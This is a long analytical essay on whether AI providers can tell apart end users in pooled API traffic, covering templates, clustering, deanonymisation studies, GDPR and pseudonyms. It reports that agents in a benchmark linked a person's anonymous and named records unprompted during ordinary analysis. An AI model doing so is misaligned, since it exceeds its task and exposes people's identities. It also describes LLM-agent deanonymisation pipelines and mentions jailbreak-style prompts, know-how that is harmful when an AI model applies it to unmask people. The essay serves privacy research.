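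The program did better than chance, at the usual 5% level of significance, on 41% of the real households and 88% of the artificial Netflix accounts. These percentages count accounts and don't measure how many films the program assigned correctly. A Netflix account met the threshold if the program assigned more than 52% of its films to the right person, barely better than a coin flip. The threshold for real households was 59%.

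Two strangers probably have less similar tastes than two people who live together, which may explain part of the gap between the results. The Netflix users had also rated at least 500 films each, so the program had plenty of evidence. If the real pool consists of colleagues or classmates, testing on a pool of unrelated people can similarly make any separation method look more accurate than it would be in use.

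Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect whether an account was shared at all, which is a small version of not knowing how many users are in a pool. Their method could flag about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged belonged to just one person. Within the flagged accounts, it assigned more than 60% of films to the right person. The method also flagged 4,072 of 54,404 real Netflix accounts as shared, but the researchers had no household records to check this result against.

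## Why applications built on fixed templates defeat separation

Most people in these tests wrote to a model about their own affairs in their own words, but many API applications send nothing like that. A translation service sends a fixed instruction with a piece of text, receives the translation, and never sends that text again. *WAKMan* (2026), a paper on managing prompt caches, calls this a single-turn workload, in which each request combines a shared template with new material that is not sent again.

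### What each signal is worth

When requests have no second turn, the provider has no conversations to link. Requests may still share much of their text, but that text comes from the template. *DualMap* (2026) found that in one set of traffic from tools and agents, 76% of requests shared at least half of their prompt with an earlier request, largely because system prompts and tool descriptions were repeated. A provider that treated long overlaps as a sign of the same user would merge almost everyone into one user.

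Overlap depends mainly on how long the template is compared with the text in its slots. *SwiftCache* (2026) reports that the cache could supply 90.7% of the prompt in multi-turn conversations, but only 6.3% in summarization and 0.1% in code completion, where the text differs with each request. In the API records that Wang and colleagues studied, the figure was up to 54%, even though almost none of the requests continued an earlier one.

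The system prompt is no help either. If every request contains it, its share is 1, and log₂(1) is 0 bits.

The timing of requests depends more on the intermediary's server than on the user. Wang and colleagues note that programs using the API often send more than 10 requests a second. If 300 people upload documents over lunch and the server then processes them at that rate, all 300 requests reach the provider within half a minute, in whatever order the queue releases them.

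That leaves the user's own words and tasks. Everyone who uses a translation tool has the same task, so a word like "translate" appears in every request and gets a TF-IDF weight of zero. The remaining evidence has to come from the slots, and many slots can't hold a user's own words. Mao and colleagues sorted the slots in their 2,163 templates into four types, several of which can appear in one template.

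| What the slot holds | Templates with such a slot |
|---|---|
| Material to work on, such as a report or code | 50.9% |
| A short setting, such as a language or username | 43.4% |
| The user's question | 24.5% |
| Background, such as the chat history | 19.5% |

Only a quarter of the templates had a slot for the user's question, and a fifth had one for background that might carry over from earlier requests. A language model did most of the sorting, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 81% of the time. The figures count templates rather than requests, and one busy application can send more requests than a thousand small ones. The projects date from January 2024 or earlier, before coding agents became common.

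### A translation tool with 1,000 users

A hypothetical translation tool called Ferry illustrates how little the user-filled parts of a template may reveal about who sent a request. Ferry's template reads "Translate this text from [language] into [language]. Return only the translation." It has 1,000 users, who each send 20 texts a month. They work in eight language pairs and send five types of document: emails, contracts, product descriptions, school letters and medical notes. Each language pair is equally common, as is each document type.

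Most users keep to one language pair and favour one type of document. The table compares two requests from the same user with two from different users.

| What the two requests share | Same user | Different users | Bits if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pair | 90% | 12.5% | 2.8 |
| Type of document | 50% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Rough length | 30% | 25% | 0.3 |

The total is 4.4 bits, but picking one user out of 1,000 takes about 10. Even this total is probably too high, because the signals overlap. For instance, people who translate from German may send more contracts.

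If two requests agreed on all three, that would narrow the 1,000 users to about 46. The odds that two random requests come from the same user start at about 1 to 1,050, and the 4.4 bits of information from this agreement raise them only to about 1 to 49, a 2% chance.

More requests wouldn't solve the problem, since a user's language pair is the same fact in the twentieth request as in the first.

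A rare name can be stronger evidence. If 1% of same-user pairs mention the same obscure company, compared with 0.001% of different-user pairs, a match adds 10 bits. Together with the other three signals, that would raise the chance that both requests came from the same user to about 95%. But a user's 20 requests make only 190 pairs, so about two pairs would match on average, and most of her requests would remain unlinked.

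Long documents are another exception. If Ferry splits a novel into 30 pieces, the provider could reassemble it because the characters' names recur across them. The provider still would not know which other documents the same person had sent.

### Why embeddings find document types

Embeddings may capture subtler differences than language and length, but they would group these requests by kind of document rather than by user, even after the provider removed the template text that makes all the requests look more alike. One user's tenancy agreement will lie nearer to a stranger's tenancy agreement than to her own letter from school.

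The likely result for Ferry is five groups of 4,000 requests, one for each type of document. A typical group would contain about 10 of a given user's 20 requests and 3,990 from other people. BCubed precision would be about 0.25% and recall about 50%, for an F score of 0.005. Also splitting the groups by language pair would raise the score to about 0.03. Both scores are lower than the roughly 0.1 from leaving every request in its own group.

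Embeddings trained to recognise authors have some of the same weakness. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites 2021 work that found such embeddings mostly reflected what authors wrote about, and a later comparison that found they captured style only loosely. But they also use more than content. In a study of Amazon reviews that the survey describes, hiding the content words and retraining the model lowered its F1 score only from 0.831 to 0.786.

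Controlling for topic doesn't produce groups small enough to be individuals. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022), Wegmann and colleagues controlled for topic by training a style model on posts from the same conversations, then used it to sort 14,756 posts into seven groups. Two posts by the same author landed in the same group 46.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for random assignment. A shared group therefore multiplies the odds of a common author by about 2.3, which is 1.2 bits of evidence. Some groups differed in simple habits. In one, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, a habit many people share.

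### Slots that hold more of the user

A companion chatbot, which talks to the same person for months, also uses a fixed template. But its slots may hold a saved memory of the user and the recent conversation, and much of that text is repeated every day. *WAKMan* describes chatbot conversations as starting from user-specific context, such as saved memories or reference documents. A coding assistant similarly resends the same project files and folder paths.

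| Signal | Translation tool | Companion chatbot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| History to join | None | Grows with each turn | Often dozens of calls |
| Slots that recur | Language pair | Saved memories | Paths and project instructions |
| Timing | Set by the server | Follows the user's replies | Follows tools and the developer |
| User's own wording | Little or none | Most of the new text | Short requests |
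| Subject | Whatever the document is about | The user's life | The user's project |

If a companion app's memory slot includes the fact that the user has a sister called Ottilie and a deaf greyhound, that one line could supply the 10 bits that Ferry's slots lack. The provider could then link conversations that have nothing else in common. So separating users depends less on whether an application uses a template than on whether the template's slots hold text that is specific to one user and recurs across their conversations.

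The companion's users would be much harder to separate if its developer removed the memory slot and started every chat afresh. They would still write in their own words, but the provider would have to rely on their style and whatever they chose to mention again.

### When the slot holds someone else's text

Long slots can mislead more than short ones. A support application may paste a customer's email into its template and ask for a draft reply. The email has plenty of style, but the style is the customer's. If a support agent answers 40 customers in a day, a method that recognised authors perfectly would count the agent as 40 different users.

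The method would also group different users together. If a customer emails the same company five times and a different agent handles each email, the method would put all five requests in one group. A signature on each email would identify the customer, who never used the application.

Contracts cause false merges for another reason. Lawyers reuse standard clauses, so two strangers who each upload a lease may send several identical paragraphs. The rare wording in those paragraphs looks like strong evidence that one user sent both leases, but it shows at most that the leases came from the same law firm or form.

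Pasted text is also common in ordinary chat. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined the 200 longest prompts in WildChat and found that most were either attempts to get round a model's restrictions or coding and writing requests with large blocks of pasted code or text. So a provider can't assume that the users who send the most text are the easiest to recognise by style.

A provider could try to separate the user's own request from the pasted text. That would help if the user typed "be firm but offer a refund" above a pasted email, but not if the application's only option is a "Draft reply" button, because the user then types no request.

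### When a model writes the request

Some applications have one model rewrite what the user typed before another answers it. This removes much of the user's style but usually leaves the subject, as happens when users polish their own prompts.

Pham and colleagues tried two rewriting tools on their conversations. One rewrote every message in more formal, active sentences. The other replaced names with placeholders such as [ORG_1] and removed signatures, emoji and catchphrases. Neither did much to stop their program from matching at least one conversation to the right user. A model compared the second tool's output with the originals and rated it about 4.8 out of 5 for preserving what the user had asked, so most of the subject matter evidently survived.

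Users of a template application may all write about nearly the same subject. If every user asks for a polite reply to a late-payment notice, rewriting the requests removes differences in writing style, and the task gives the provider nothing else to tell users apart. Placeholders make separation even harder because they replace the name of each user's employer with the same [ORG_1].

If the intermediary uses the provider's model for both the rewriting and the request that follows, the provider receives the user's original words in the first request. As with conversation summaries, it can also link the second request to the first by finding its own model's output in the second. If the intermediary does the rewriting on its own servers, the provider has neither the original words nor that link.

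In coding agent sessions, much of a supposed user's text may come from software. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied how developers phrase their requests. They took the first user message of each session in SWE-Chat, the collection of coding sessions that Pham and colleagues also used, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. On review, they found that more than half of these messages were not simply a developer's words.

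| First "user" message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the developer | 718 | 45% |
| Written by an agent | 542 | 34% |
| Wrapped in text by a tool | 273 | 17% |
| Unclear template, or only a link or command | 56 | 4% |

Two programs account for most of the text that developers didn't write. Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent sets out a plan before changing any code, produced 523 of the 542 agent-written messages. A tool called Conductor wrapped 221 of the 273 others. The shares could therefore be very different among developers who use other software. The shares also cover only the first message of each session, and later messages may contain more typed text.

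Grouping these messages by style might place hundreds of plans together because Claude wrote them all. But each plan describes a particular project, so its content could link a developer's sessions. Anthropic could also trace a plan back to the session that produced it if Claude wrote it through Anthropic's own API.

For the tests on SWE-Chat, Pham and colleagues removed system prompts and tool definitions, but the cleaning steps they list do not include removing plans. Some of their program's success at grouping "users' prompts" may therefore come from Claude's descriptions of what the users were building.

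### Template traffic in WildChat

Templates are common even in WildChat, a dataset that people often treat as a record of human conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the latest release. The ten most common made up more than 15%.

| What the template asks for | Conversations | What seems to fill the slot |
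|---|---|---|
| Chat as a character called Zexy in a game's group | 200,698 | Players' messages |
| Write prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | An idea for a picture |
| Decide whether a text is a job description | 24,949 | A possible job advert |
| Label names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 | A financial document |
| Translate a recipe's text from English to French | 15,589 | A recipe |

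In the job advert and recipe requests, the template's slots are filled with other people's text. Zexy is a different problem, because a request from a group chat may contain messages from several players, and even a perfect method could not assign such a request to one person.

Nine of the ten most common templates appeared in sudden bursts after September 2024, which suggests programs running large jobs. The exception, the Midjourney template, may be a popular prompt that many people copied. A shared opening can therefore come from one program or from thousands of unconnected people, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

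The user labels also became less reliable during the bursts. The numbers of conversations and distinct IP addresses rose together, while the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. Programs may have sent their requests through many addresses, which would make a single operator count as many new users. A researcher testing separation on this part of WildChat could therefore mark a correct grouping as wrong.

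The 500-character rule probably misses many templates. It can't detect a template that is shorter than 500 characters or has a slot near the beginning, and Hicke and Tomlinson expect that it missed some API-like traffic. The 39% also doesn't measure how common templates are in API traffic generally, since WildChat came from a free chat website.

### When grouping finds customers

Templates can produce groups of relay traffic that look excellent but are wrong. API customers tend to write their own system prompts, so sorting a relay's traffic by system prompt should separate its customers, or at least their programs.

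A relay might have 50 business customers, each with one template and 1,000 end users who send 20 requests apiece. The provider would find 50 tight, clearly separated groups that stay the same from week to week. This grouping would have a BCubed F score of 1 when measured against the list of customers. Against the 50,000 end users, recall would still be perfect, but precision would be 0.1% and the F score 0.002.

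The groups would match real customers less neatly. A company with a translation tool and a support tool would appear as two groups, and a new version of either template might add a third. Two small companies that copied the same public template would appear as one group.

These groups are useful if the provider wants to tell the relay which customer's program is sending worrying requests. But it is a mistake to call each group a user, because if the provider blocked a group over a few bad requests, it could cut off 1,000 people.

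### How a provider can tell that it has failed

Clustering programs return groups whether or not they can separate the users in the data, so the provider needs checks that don't depend on how neat the groups look.

Before grouping any requests, the provider can recover the template, estimate how many independent bits the slots supply, and compare that with the number needed to tell users apart in a pool of plausible size. It can also count how many requests contain one of its model's earlier replies. If Ferry's slots supply 4.4 bits and almost no request contains an earlier reply, the provider has little reason to try grouping the requests.

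After grouping the requests, the provider can test whether something other than the user explains the groups. If the type of document predicts nearly every request's group, the program has sorted the requests by document type instead of by user, since most users would send a mixture of types.

Changing the settings can also show that an estimate is unreliable. If a slightly stricter threshold changes the estimate from 60 users to 4,000, the data don't support either number. A stable estimate is only weak evidence that the groups correspond to users, because groups based on document types or customers' templates can also be stable.

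A harder test is to run the program on a shuffled copy of the traffic. Each artificial request takes its language pair from one real request, its document type from another and its arrival time from a third. This keeps every value as common as before but breaks up any combination of habits that belonged to one person. If the program finds equally tight groups in the copy, its original groups are no evidence of individual users. Tighter groups in the real traffic wouldn't prove that the program had separated individuals, since whole professions might share the same combinations.

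The most direct check would be for the provider to send the intermediary 200 randomly chosen links and ask how many of them connect requests from the same account. The intermediary could reply with just a number, without identifying anyone. If the links were based on Ferry's 4.4 bits, about four of the 200 would be correct.

### What the provider can still report

Even when the provider can't separate users, it can describe the application as a whole. Without linking requests, it can report that Ferry translates documents, that 80 of last month's 20,000 requests contained instructions for making weapons, and that the number has doubled since spring. It can't tell whether one person sent all 80 or 80 people sent one each, but the intermediary can, from its own records.

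The provider can also give a range for the number of users, but it may be very wide. Ferry's 20,000 requests came from at least one person and at most 20,000. To narrow this, the provider could divide the total by the number of requests a typical user sends to a similar application that does supply identifiers.

Uneven use makes it hard to define a typical number of requests per user. In the Alibaba API records, 15% of customers sent 90% of the requests. If Ferry's 1,000 users were equally uneven, 150 of them would send 120 requests each, and the other 850 would average about 2.4. Dividing the 20,000 requests by the heavy users' average gives an estimate of 167 users, while using the light users' average gives about 8,500. The provider could reasonably report between a couple of hundred and several thousand users. That range is enough to tell a busy service from one person's script, but it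 doesn't help identify who sent a particular request.

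## What separation costs in privacy

When an application's slots hold text that is specific to one user, a provider that separates the users builds a profile of each one. The provider already had each person's requests, but they were scattered among thousands of others. Each request it adds makes the profile more detailed. These users gave the provider no name or identifier, and someone using the writing assistant Quill may not even know that a second company receives what she types.

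### What joined requests reveal

Suppose the trainee nurse sends Quill five requests over four months.

| Month | Request | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| March | Improve a reflection on a hospital placement | She is training as a nurse |
| April | Make a letter to a landlord less angry | She rents a flat in Exeter |
| May | Translate a birthday card for an aunt into Portuguese | She has Portuguese-speaking family |
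| June | Shorten a list of questions for a midwife | Somebody is pregnant |
| June | Ask to move the next placement to January | She wants a delay |

Thousands of people could have sent any one of these requests. Together they suggest that a trainee nurse in Exeter is pregnant and has not yet told her university why she wants a delay, even though she never wrote this down anywhere.

The group also narrows down who she is. Suppose the city has 130,000 people, one in 200 of them is training as a nurse, and one in 100 has Portuguese-speaking relatives. If the two facts are independent, six or seven people fit both, and the name of her ward might narrow that to one.

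Chatbots can draw out more personal detail than a search engine does. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions knee pain. That reveals little, but the assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the answer may include a place, a date and a sport.

A stored profile is also available to people other than the team that built it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list rogue employees, intelligence agencies and criminals among those who might identify people in a dataset. They also caution against relying on a company's lack of motive, because an accident or outside pressure could lead it to identify someone anyway. If the provider has made a false merge, the profile will also attribute a stranger's requests to the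 user.

### From a group to a name

Identifying someone from their writing used to take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that work language models can now do.

Researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per profile.

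A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The program summarised each account, used embeddings to find the 100 most similar candidates, and had a reasoning model choose one or decline to answer. A higher confidence threshold made the matches more reliable but reduced the number of people found.

| Method | People found when 90% of matches are right | People found when 99% are right |
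|---|---|---|
| Comparing listed attributes, such as city and employer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

When the pool of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people the full method found at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. Recognising people by writing style alone gets harder much faster as the pool grows. The full method relied mainly on facts people had mentioned about their lives and work.

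A provider that joined a user's conversations would make that user easier to identify, because more details could be matched with the person's other writing. In one experiment, researchers split the posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, by forum, and tried to match the sets using only the films discussed in them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose sets had ten or more.

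These results probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Users who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they may mention their jobs and cities more freely than others. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should carry over to other people.

They also make a stronger claim, which their data can't support. In a test on Reddit users, they estimated precision with this formula:

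precision = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + *π* × FMR + (1 − *π*) × FPIR)

Here *π* is the share of profiles that have a true match among the candidates. Of those profiles, TPR is the share that the program matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches wrongly. FPIR is the share of profiles without a true match that it matches anyway. The researchers estimate that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a true match, the program could correctly match about 9% of those profiles at 90% precision.

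At those rates, the program could wrongly match only about one in a million of the profiles that have no match. Even if it made no mistakes on the 5,000 such profiles in the test, the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000 (the usual 95% limit), which would make precision about 1.5%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about searches in which almost nobody has a match.

The study also started from complete forum accounts, so its posts were already grouped by person. In pooled traffic, a provider would first have to group the requests by user, and a false merge would mix two people's clues.

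#### Interviews and chat logs

Two tests used text from people who had not published their identities alongside it. Anthropic released interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI, after removing names and other details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not fully verify them. Ko and colleagues used a different agent on the same collection and confirmed six names. Scientists are unusually easy to identify this way because they publish papers about the work they describe.

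Ko and colleagues' other test is closer to pooled API traffic. They had 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group and no record of who had held which session. A model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, leaving out those mostly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search.

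The agent gave one name, which was correct. It used location and affiliation to find a broad set of candidates, then narrowed the set by role and research topics. Using publication details, it reduced the set to a few people, then compared events mentioned in the chats with public career histories. The agent had to combine cues from unlabelled conversations, which required some separation of users.

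At most 12 people could have written the logs. The researchers used the group's membership to check the agent's answer, but the agent did not choose from a list of the 12, so the result is more impressive than a one-in-12 guess. But it succeeded only once, and most of the other conversations led only to a broad set of candidates. The person it identified also had a public research career. Ko and colleagues say their case studies can't establish how often such identification would happen.

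They also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In a benchmark of artificial data, an agent received two tables of 10 records each, one named and one anonymous, with exactly one person in both. It was asked to do ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. A provider's analyst who asked an agent to summarise a suspicious group could therefore receive a person's name without asking for it.

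A provider that also runs its own chatbot may not need the open web, because it can compare the group with conversations from named accounts. PromptAnonBench imitates this situation.

### Whether an inferred group is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Under Recital 26, which explains that phrase, companies should consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, including singling them out.

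The EDPB interprets identification broadly, as distinguishing a person from others in a given context so that she can be treated differently, even if her name is unknown. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies him, even though many people there match one half of it. The values in template slots can identify a user in the same way, when several common values occur together only in that user's requests.

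Another of the EDPB's examples closely resembles separating users. Several websites send an advertising company a pseudonym based on each visitor's device, with no name, email or IP address. The company uses the pseudonym to link visits across sites and choose adverts. The EDPB considers the visitors identified or identifiable to that company, because the company can distinguish them and treat them differently. On this reading, a provider that reliably separated one user's requests would have identified her in law, even if it never learned her name.

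Reliability matters because a technique has to be precise enough to distinguish the individual. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) summarises "No Record Isolation", one of the EDPB's three criteria, as whether someone could single out an individual record. A group built on a unique folder path probably singles someone out, while a group of 4,000 translation requests from Ferry's 1,000 users does not. The EDPB would treat a dataset that mixes identifiable and non-identifiable people as entirely personal data unless the holder handles the two parts separately.

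However, putting requests in a vague group does not make them anonymous. One of Ferry's users may have uploaded her own medical notes, which are personal data whether or not anyone groups them.

The guidelines are a draft, and the consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The broad reading is also disputed. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* describes an earlier EDPB event at which some participants from the debate over online advertising asked the board to reconsider using singling out as a test. Others insisted that any identifier that lets a company target an individual is personal data.

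#### The EU Court's ruling in EDPS v SRB

The main recent judgment on this question is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), delivered on 4 September. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to an outside firm under codes instead of names. The Court set aside a lower court's decision that had favoured the Board.

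Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that, under the ruling, personal opinions necessarily relate to the person who holds them. A prompt in pooled traffic that complains about a landlord therefore relates to its author, whoever receives it.

Pseudonymised data may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The same requests could then have a different legal status at Quill than at its provider.

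The Court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collector's position. If Quill can identify its users, it must tell them who receives their text, even if those recipients can't identify anyone. If intermediaries comply, this notice is the main way an end user would learn that a provider exists.

According to the official notice, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU applied Regulation 2018/1725. That regulation covers EU institutions and defines personal data in the same terms as the GDPR.

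The second point helps a provider less than it might seem, because separating users creates a way to distinguish them. The EDPB also counts a person as indirectly identifiable if the holder could pass the data to someone else who can identify her. A provider that plans to report suspicious groups to the intermediary, so that the intermediary can find the account, would be doing that.

Replacing a user's name with "group 417" does not amount to pseudonymisation. Article 4(5) of the GDPR reserves that term for data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. If a user's prompts contain enough to identify her, a reader can attribute them to her without any additional information.

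### Whether a processor may create the group

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which processes the data on the controller's behalf. Quill would normally be the controller of its users' text, and the provider would often be Quill's processor.

In that arrangement, the provider's inability to identify users doesn't matter. The EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective, so that a company can't escape the rules by outsourcing. Its example is a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers. Quill can likewise identify its account holders, so their requests, and any groups the provider makes from them, would be personal data for both companies.

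Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If Quill has contracted the provider to look for misuse spread over several requests, grouping requests by user may fall within those instructions. If the provider groups them to enforce its own policies or to study its market, it has chosen the purpose itself and is legally a controller for that work. It then needs its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that the users' rights do not override. It must also normally inform the people concerned, which is difficult for a company that has no contact with them. The intermediary could agree to inform them through its privacy notice.

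Article 5(1)(c) also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Separation can find this test hard to meet, because a provider can often act on a single request by sending its ID to the intermediary, which can look up the account. Anthropic advises its customers to store an ID with each API call so that they can find specific content in their own systems. Grouping requests is easier to justify when the misuse is visible only across several of them, or when the intermediary keeps no records.

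Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that does not need to know who people are doesn't have to collect extra information merely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it can't identify someone, most of that person's rights to see, correct or erase data do not apply unless they supply information that allows the organisation to identify them.

Once the traffic is separated, the nurse could send the provider one of her old prompts and ask for the rest of her data, and the provider could look up the group containing that prompt. But if the group contained a false merge, the provider would send her another person's prompts. If she asked it to erase her data and the group was incomplete, some of her requests would remain. A grouping that is accurate enough to guide an investigator may be far too inaccurate for disclosing or erasing data.

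### Proposed changes to the EU definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposed text, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), would have added that information is not necessarily personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person".

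The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that change and kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It also added a provision on pseudonymised data, but people disagree about what it would do.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes the new Article 25a as reflecting the EDPS v SRB ruling. Data could be personal for a controller and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The privacy group noyb thinks the change is much broader and would regularly put user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

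Little would change for a provider that acts as a processor, according to the law firm. Under noyb's reading, a provider acting for itself might treat a hashed user ID, and perhaps an inferred group, as not covered by the law. Companies would also largely decide for themselves whether their data counted as personal.

Another part of the Council's text could matter more because, according to noyb, it would create a presumption that the legitimate interest of companies that use or train AI outweighs the individual's. A provider might then have a lawful basis for grouping users even if the groups were personal data.

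None of this is law yet. On 24 November 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still described the negotiations as waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position.

### When separation protects people

Separation can also protect end users. A provider that can point to one person's requests has an alternative to suspending the intermediary's whole account.

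That benefit depends on what happens after the provider finds the group. The provider can't simply block the person behind it without an end-user identifier, because it would have to recognise each new request as hers when it arrived. The intermediary would usually have to close her account instead.

Some privacy protections also depend on knowing which records come from the same person. Anthropic's Clio, a system that summarises what people use Claude for, withholds topics that come from too few users or conversations. Suppose a similar system publishes a topic only if at least 50 users raised it, and only one person asks about a rare illness, in 60 conversations. If the system counts every pooled conversation as a separate user, it will publish the topic. Even if it groups her conversations imperfectly, into eight groups instead of one, it will count her as eight users and withhold the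 topic.

Differential privacy has a similar requirement. It adds random noise to published figures so that no individual's data can change the result much. For any possible output *S*, the method *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) = *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) = *S*)

where *D* and *D*′ are two versions of the data and a smaller *ε* gives more protection. In user-level differential privacy, the versions differ by everything that one person sent. To count conversations about a topic, the system limits how many each user can add and scales the noise to that limit.

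Suppose the limit is five and *ε* is 1. If the provider has split the nurse's 20 conversations into four groups of five, all 20 count. Her real *ε* is then 4, so her presence could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 55 instead of the intended 2.7.

False merges do little harm here. Two people in one group share one allowance of five, so the published figures omit some data without reducing anyone's protection. For blocking accounts, false splits are preferable to false merges, so a provider shouldn't use the same grouping for both purposes.

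A much simpler method is to count each API key as one user. If everyone on Quill counts as one user, the nurse can't pass a threshold of 50 alone. This method could still overcount a person with several keys, and the figures would omit topics that thousands of people raise through one application. But the provider avoids profiling anyone, so the need for these protections is at most a weak argument for separation.

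### Pseudonyms supplied by the intermediary

An intermediary that sends an end-user identifier gives the provider the same kind of grouping without any inference. The two approaches create different risks.

| | Pseudonym from the intermediary | Group inferred by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the intermediary's accounts | Depends on the text and the size of the pool |
| Who knows about it | The intermediary, which can tell its users | Possibly only the provider |
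| Changing it | The intermediary can replace it on a schedule | The user would have to change her habits |
| Main weakness | The intermediary may send false or careless values | Wrong links and hidden profiles |

The pseudonym is more accurate than inferring groups from the text because the intermediary knows which account sent each request, though two people may share an account and one person may open several. It is also easier to control, because the intermediary can see exactly what it sends, mention it in a privacy notice, and stop sending it. Neither the intermediary nor the user can see whether a provider is inferring groups from the text.

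Sending a pseudonym still gives users less privacy than sending no identifier. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* notes that pseudonyms can preserve confidentiality while making records easier to link. A stable pseudonym lets the provider link a user's requests even in an application like Ferry, where it could not link them by inference.

How the intermediary makes the value also affects privacy. A plain hash of an email address would follow OpenAI's advice but give weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. An ordinary graphics card can compute more than a billion simple hashes a second, so it could hash a list of a billion addresses in about a second. A provider that runs a consumer service already has such a list for its own users.

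Plain hashes also let the provider link a person's traffic across applications. If Quill and the railway both hash the nurse's email address with the same standard function, the provider receives the same value from both.

A keyed hash avoids both problems. The intermediary combines the address with a long secret that it never sends:

pseudonym = *H*(secret, email address, month)

The provider can't match a list of addresses to pseudonyms without the secret, and each intermediary's secret produces a different pseudonym for the same address. Including the month changes each user's pseudonym every month, so the provider can't use the pseudonym to link her requests across months. The intermediary can still identify the user behind a pseudonym by recomputing the pseudonyms for its own accounts.

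Rotation makes enforcement harder, because a user the provider has blocked would return under a new pseudonym the next month unless the intermediary kept the block in place itself. Rotation also protects users only if the provider does not infer links between pseudonyms. If Quill's template includes a saved note that the user "keeps bees in Devon", the note connects his March pseudonym to his April one.

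A dishonest intermediary could hide a heavy abuser by giving every request a new pseudonym, or put several customers under the same one. The provider can catch some of this without profiling anyone. If a request resends a conversation that began under a different pseudonym, either the intermediary has changed the pseudonym or two accounts have shared a conversation. The provider could therefore use conversation matching to audit the pseudonyms it receives, which is a much narrower use than grouping everything a person has sent.

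### Limiting what a provider infers

A provider that separates users can limit how long the groups last, how widely they reach and what it does with them, but each limit leaves some misuse undetected.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete requests and groups quickly | How much of a person's life one group covers | Misuse spread over months |
| Keep groups within one key or account | Profiles that combine several applications | People who move between applications |
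| Group only around a flagged request | The number of people profiled | Patterns in which no request looks suspicious |
| Never match groups to named accounts | Naming by the provider | People already banned under their own names |

Short retention reduces what a group can reveal. With a 30-day limit, the nurse's placement in March and her questions for a midwife in June would never appear in the same group. But if someone sends one part of a forbidden task each week for 12 weeks, the provider never holds more than five of the 12 parts at once.

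A retention limit has to cover everything the provider derives from the requests. A provider that deletes the text after 30 days but keeps embeddings, hashed folder paths or a summary of each group can keep adding to a user's profile. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention would prevent grouping over time only if it also covered this derived data.

Keeping groups within one key stops a provider from combining the nurse's letters on Quill with her journeys on the railway. But a key is an imperfect boundary, because gateways may spread one customer's requests over several keys or put many applications behind a single key. For a relay, a better boundary would be the individual application, which the provider can usually recognise from its system prompt.

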